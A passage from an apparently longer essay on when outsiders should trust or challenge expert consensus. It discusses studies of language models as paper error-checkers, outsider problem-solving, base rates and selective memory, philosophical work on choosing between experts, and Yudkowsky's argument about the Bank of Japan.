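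Language models can also check a paper directly for mistakes. A useful error-checker catches many real errors (true alarms) and seldom objects to sound work (false alarms). Recent studies measure one or the other. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) tested two older open models on papers with 145 verified errors. The better one, Pixtral-Large, caught about two-thirds of the invalid statistical claims, but at most 36% of the places where numbers contradicted each other. Neither model caught any case where the text reported a trend backwards. When Pixtral-Large had only the text, explicitly instructing it to verify the paper raised its overall detection rate from 18% to 25%.

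*Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026) asked three open models whether articles from eight journals contained "clear errors". The main problem was false alarms. One model answered yes for almost every article, and another did so for over 90% of the articles in six of the journals. If a model flags 90% of sound papers, a flag multiplies the odds that a paper is faulty by at most 1/0.9, or about 1.1, even if the model flags every faulty paper. Accusing experts of self-interest is similarly uninformative, because critics make that accusation against every consensus.

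Stronger models do much better. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) gave several systems clean copies of papers on astrophysics and machine learning, and had a panel judge each objection. For most systems, fewer than 10% of objections were clearly wrong. But this is the share of objections that are false, not the share of sound papers that receive a false objection. GPT-5.5 raised 131 objections to 15 clean machine-learning papers, and the panel judged 12 of them clearly false. On average, each paper received nearly nine objections, most of them reasonable, and almost one that was clearly false. More structured instructions reduced the false objections to nine and the total to 69, so the share of false ones rose from 9% to 13%.

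An outsider who receives nine objections must still judge whether any of them undermines the paper's main claim, which takes much of the knowledge the outsider lacks. Checking papers one at a time also misses errors in how one paper uses another. A good checker might have questioned why Losada and Heaphy subtracted 16, but would have found nothing wrong in Porter and Jick's five sentences, because the error was in the papers that cited them.

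### Distance from the field

Outsiders sometimes solve problems that defeat specialists. *Marginality and Problem Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search* (Jeppesen and Lakhani, 2009) examines 166 scientific problems that the laboratories of 26 firms had failed to solve. The firms offered prizes for solutions through InnoCentive, a company that runs such contests, and more than 12,000 scientists took an interest. The further a solver's expertise was from the field of the problem, the more likely they were to win. Women also did better than men, which Jeppesen and Lakhani attribute to women's position outside the scientific establishment.

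One explanation for the advantage of distance is that outsiders approach a problem differently. A problem that is hard from one point of view may be easy from another, just as a circle is awkward to describe with horizontal and vertical coordinates but easy with an angle and a radius. A physicist once solved a difficult problem in chemical engineering by applying electromagnetism.

This is good evidence that outsiders have useful ideas, but weak evidence that they know which of their ideas are good. There were over 70 interested scientists for every problem, so most of them cannot have won. The firms tested each proposal without knowing who had sent it, and could reject the bad ones. They had also already identified problems they couldn't solve, whereas a critic of a consensus must first show that there is a problem.

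In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin studied what keeps outsiders away from a speciality. They compared the specialities of 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active with similar ones whose leading scientist lived. After a death, the scientist's collaborators published less in the speciality, while other scientists published about 8% more. These additional papers were unusually likely to become highly cited, and many of the scientists who wrote them were new to the subject.

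The result suggests that a dominant figure can discourage good work by others, even without trying to. This partly supports Lewis's first claim, because a field that rivals avoid will be slower to find its mistakes. But the newcomers were professional scientists from neighbouring specialities, not laypeople. Also, citations measure attention, so a field may cite the newcomers heavily even if it was not wrong before they came.

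People who reject a consensus in everyday life are a different group. In *Knowledge overconfidence is associated with anti-consensus views on controversial scientific issues* (2022), Light, Fernbach and colleagues ran five studies on subjects such as vaccines, genetically modified food and climate change. They asked people how strongly they opposed the scientific consensus and how well they understood the issue, then tested their knowledge. The strongest opponents tended to know the least and to think they knew the most.

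The pattern is not universal. *Examining the Gap between Science and Public Opinion about Genetically Modified Food* found that people who thought they knew more were more likely to accept the scientific view on the safety of such food and on the human causes of global warming. But people who actually knew more about global warming were less likely to accept the scientific view of its causes, and the study found no explanation for this. *People with more extreme attitudes towards science have self-confidence in their understanding* reports that people with stronger attitudes are more confident, whether or not their knowledge justifies it.

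Light and colleagues studied only consensuses that they considered sound. Opponents were bound to be mistaken, so their low scores on a test of the facts are not surprising. A fair test of dissent would include some unfounded consensuses and check whether the people who rejected those also knew little. Still, the study gives doubters a good reason not to count their feeling of understanding the subject as evidence.

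### Rare errors and selective memory

The share of an outsider's challenges that are correct depends on how common unfounded consensuses are, as well as on the outsider's accuracy. Suppose an outsider who is right 70% of the time about single findings is equally accurate about consensuses, and so challenges 70% of the unfounded ones and 30% of the sound ones. If 50 consensuses in 1,000 are unfounded, the outsider makes 35 correct challenges and 285 mistaken ones, so 11% of the challenges are correct. The figure would be 70% only if half of all consensuses were unfounded.

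| Share of consensuses that are unfounded | Correct challenges if the outsider challenges 30% of sound ones | Correct challenges if the outsider challenges 3% of sound ones |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 11% | 55% |
| 20% | 37% | 85% |
| 50% | 70% | 96% |

Outsiders improve the accuracy of their challenges far more by challenging fewer sound consensuses than by catching more unfounded ones. In the first row, an outsider who caught every unfounded consensus but also challenged 30% of the sound ones would be right in only 15% of their challenges. The table's figures are made up to illustrate the arithmetic, since nobody knows what share of consensuses are unfounded.

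People tend to overestimate how often critics of a consensus are right because they remember the consensuses that fell. Popular histories of science include the doctors who mocked hand-washing and the geologists who rejected continental drift, but there is no reason for them to include the thousands of times someone challenged an accepted view and was simply wrong. Suppose the public remembers all 35 of the correct challenges above but only one in 20 of the 285 mistaken ones, or about 14. Critics will then seem to have been right about 71% of the time, when the true figure is 11%.

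Jeppesen and Lakhani recount how the British Parliament offered a prize of up to £20,000 in 1714 for a way to find longitude at sea. Isaac Newton, who advised the board that judged the entries, insisted that the solution had to come from astronomy, but John Harrison, a carpenter and clockmaker, solved the problem with a clock. The story is a favourite among those told about outsiders, but the prize attracted a huge number of proposals, and few people can name any of the other entrants.

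The same objection applies to any list of unfounded consensuses. Irrigation's share of food, the positivity ratio and bite-mark matching are well documented because critics investigated them and were at least partly right. These cases show that a field can agree on an unsupported claim for decades, but not how often this happens or how often a person with similar suspicions would be right.

### Choosing between experts

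Philosophers have mostly studied this question from the layperson's point of view. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), Alvin Goldman asked how a novice who can't judge the subject could reasonably choose between two experts who disagree. He listed five kinds of evidence the novice could use, all with known weaknesses.

| Evidence | Why it may mislead |
|---|---|
| The arguments each expert gives, and how well each answers the other | A fluent speaker can sound as if he has won |
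| How many other experts agree with each | Some may only be copying |
| What third parties say about the experts' competence, including credentials | The people who award the credentials may share the error |
| The experts' interests and biases | Sound experts have interests too |
| The experts' past record | The novice must be able to check it |

Goldman and the economists who studied cascades reached much the same conclusion about the second kind. Goldman's example is a guru whose followers would believe him whether he was right or wrong.

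Goldman thought that an expert's past record might be the novice's best guide. Some claims that only an expert can work out become easy for anyone to check later. A novice cannot calculate the date of an eclipse, but can see on the day whether the astronomer was right. Many experts, however, rarely say anything a layperson could check in this way. Selective memory also damages this kind of evidence more than any other. A record is good evidence only if it includes the failed forecasts, but a critic who foresaw one disaster will be introduced by that success, and the audience won't hear about his other forecasts.

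In *Is Critical Thinking Epistemically Responsible?* (2005), Michael Huemer compared three ways of dealing with a disputed public question: adopting the view of most experts, suspending judgement, and studying the arguments and deciding for oneself. He argued that the third, which teachers usually recommend, is normally the least reliable. He reasoned that if someone studies for a few hours and agrees with the experts, they could have reached the same conclusion by deferring to them, and if they disagree, the experts are still more likely to be right.

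Suppose that the experts' consensus is right on 90% of yes-or-no questions, that a careful layperson is right on 70%, and that their errors are independent. When they disagree, either the experts are right and the layperson is wrong (0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27) or the reverse (0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07). The experts are therefore right in 0.27 out of 0.34 cases, or 79%. The layperson's doubt is evidence against the consensus, since it lowers the chance that the experts are right from 90% to 79%, but it would justify switching sides only if the layperson were more reliable than the experts on the question at hand.

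Huemer's argument concerns averages, so famous cases of overturned consensus do not refute it. If experts are right 90% of the time, they will be wrong about 100 questions in every 1,000, enough to account for the famous cases. But nobody has measured the averages. Huemer assumes that experts are much more reliable than people who study the arguments for themselves, which is very plausible for virology and less plausible for bite-mark analysis. His advice to defer to experts also assumes that a layperson knows who the experts are. A parent who followed it in 1995 would have got one answer about reading from teachers and another from psychologists.

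Nathan Ballantyne's *Epistemic Trespassing* (2019) examines "trespassers", experts in one field who pass judgement in another where they lack competence. One of his examples is Linus Pauling, a chemist with two Nobel prizes who recommended huge doses of vitamin C against disease. Success in their own field makes trespassers confident, and they know too little about the other to notice what they have missed. Ballantyne accepts that trespassing can be justified, for instance if the trespasser's skills carry over to the new field. But he warns that trespassers are badly placed to judge whether their skills carry over, and he recommends working with people from that field.

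Selective memory can also bias this argument in the opposite direction. Pauling's error is famous partly because he was such a great scientist, while few people remember the physicists who quietly corrected someone else's statistics. Sokal was a trespasser in psychology, but his mathematics applied there too, and one of his co-authors was a psychologist, as Ballantyne advises. Pauling's example shows that a great reputation in one subject offers little protection against error in another, but not how often trespassers are wrong.

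### The Bank of Japan

The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky is a well-known opponent of deference. In *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), he tries to argue from incentives rather than from famous mistakes. He says nobody should expect to outguess the price of a large company's shares, because thousands of clever people can earn a fortune by correcting any error. But an error can last where nobody profits from correcting it, and an amateur might notice it.

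He names three general causes. Sometimes decision-makers gain little from getting a decision right. Sometimes they can't get reliable information that somebody else has. And sometimes a system is stuck in several places at once, so nobody can improve it by acting alone. Academic publishing is an example of the third cause. Researchers send their best work to prestigious journals because employers value those journals, and the journals stay prestigious because they get the best work.

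Yudkowsky's main example is the Bank of Japan, which he thought was creating far too little money. A friend asked how he could know better than the bank's own economists. He answered that the bank's governors earned no bonus when the economy grew, and that no outsider could make money by correcting them. Investors who saw the mistake could only price it into Japanese shares. Within a month, new leaders at the bank began creating money on a vast scale. The economy then grew by 2.3%, which he took as confirmation of his view.

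The confirmation is weak, because one good year after a change of policy shows little about what caused the growth. Japan's government also increased its spending in 2013, and growth fell to almost nothing in 2014, when the government raised the sales tax.

Yudkowsky writes that he chose between economists and trusted those whose earlier predictions had come true, which is Goldman's fifth kind of evidence. So this wasn't really a case of an amateur against the experts. He later learned that Nobel laureates had criticised the bank too. He also calls the example cherry-picked and admits that he had wrongly endorsed the journalist Gary Taubes's theories about the causes of obesity. He is more candid than most critics, but he concedes the point about memory.

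Yudkowsky's theory of incentives withstands the objection better because it doesn't depend on remembered cases. But like the accusation of self-interest, it fits sound consensuses as well as unfounded ones. Hardly any scientist gets a bonus for discovering that colleagues are wrong, and Yudkowsky doesn't count how often his three causes lie behind each kind of consensus. An outsider can use the causes to identify where an error would survive, but not to determine whether anyone has made one.

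In reply, Lewis asked for a track record. He found the book's evidence weak, since the argument about Japan came from recognised economists and another example was a medical treatment that Yudkowsky had tried on one person. Lewis thought that when Yudkowsky's circle took its own positions on academic questions, specialists who looked at the work were usually unimpressed. He thought it more likely that the circle was overconfident than that so many fields were failing. One of Yudkowsky's defenders answered that this did not match his experience of talking to physicists, and that new ideas can take decades to spread through a field.

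Lewis's own evidence has the same gap because he, like his opponents, drew up their record from the cases he could recall. Neither side had a full list of the times these critics had disagreed with experts, so neither could say how often the critics had been right. The forecasting projects avoid this problem because they fix the list of findings in advance and count every answer. A critic could do much the same by writing down each disagreement with a field, along with a probability and a date for checking it.

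Lewis separates what a person should believe from what is worth investigating, so a critic can work as if a doubt were correct while still thinking that the experts are probably right. Even if Nick Brown had seen only a one-in-ten chance that he had found a serious error, he would have had good reason to write to Sokal, because an e-mail takes little effort and the ratio was reaching soldiers and managers. A patient who stops taking HIV drugs on a one-in-ten chance that Duesberg is right takes a much greater risk.
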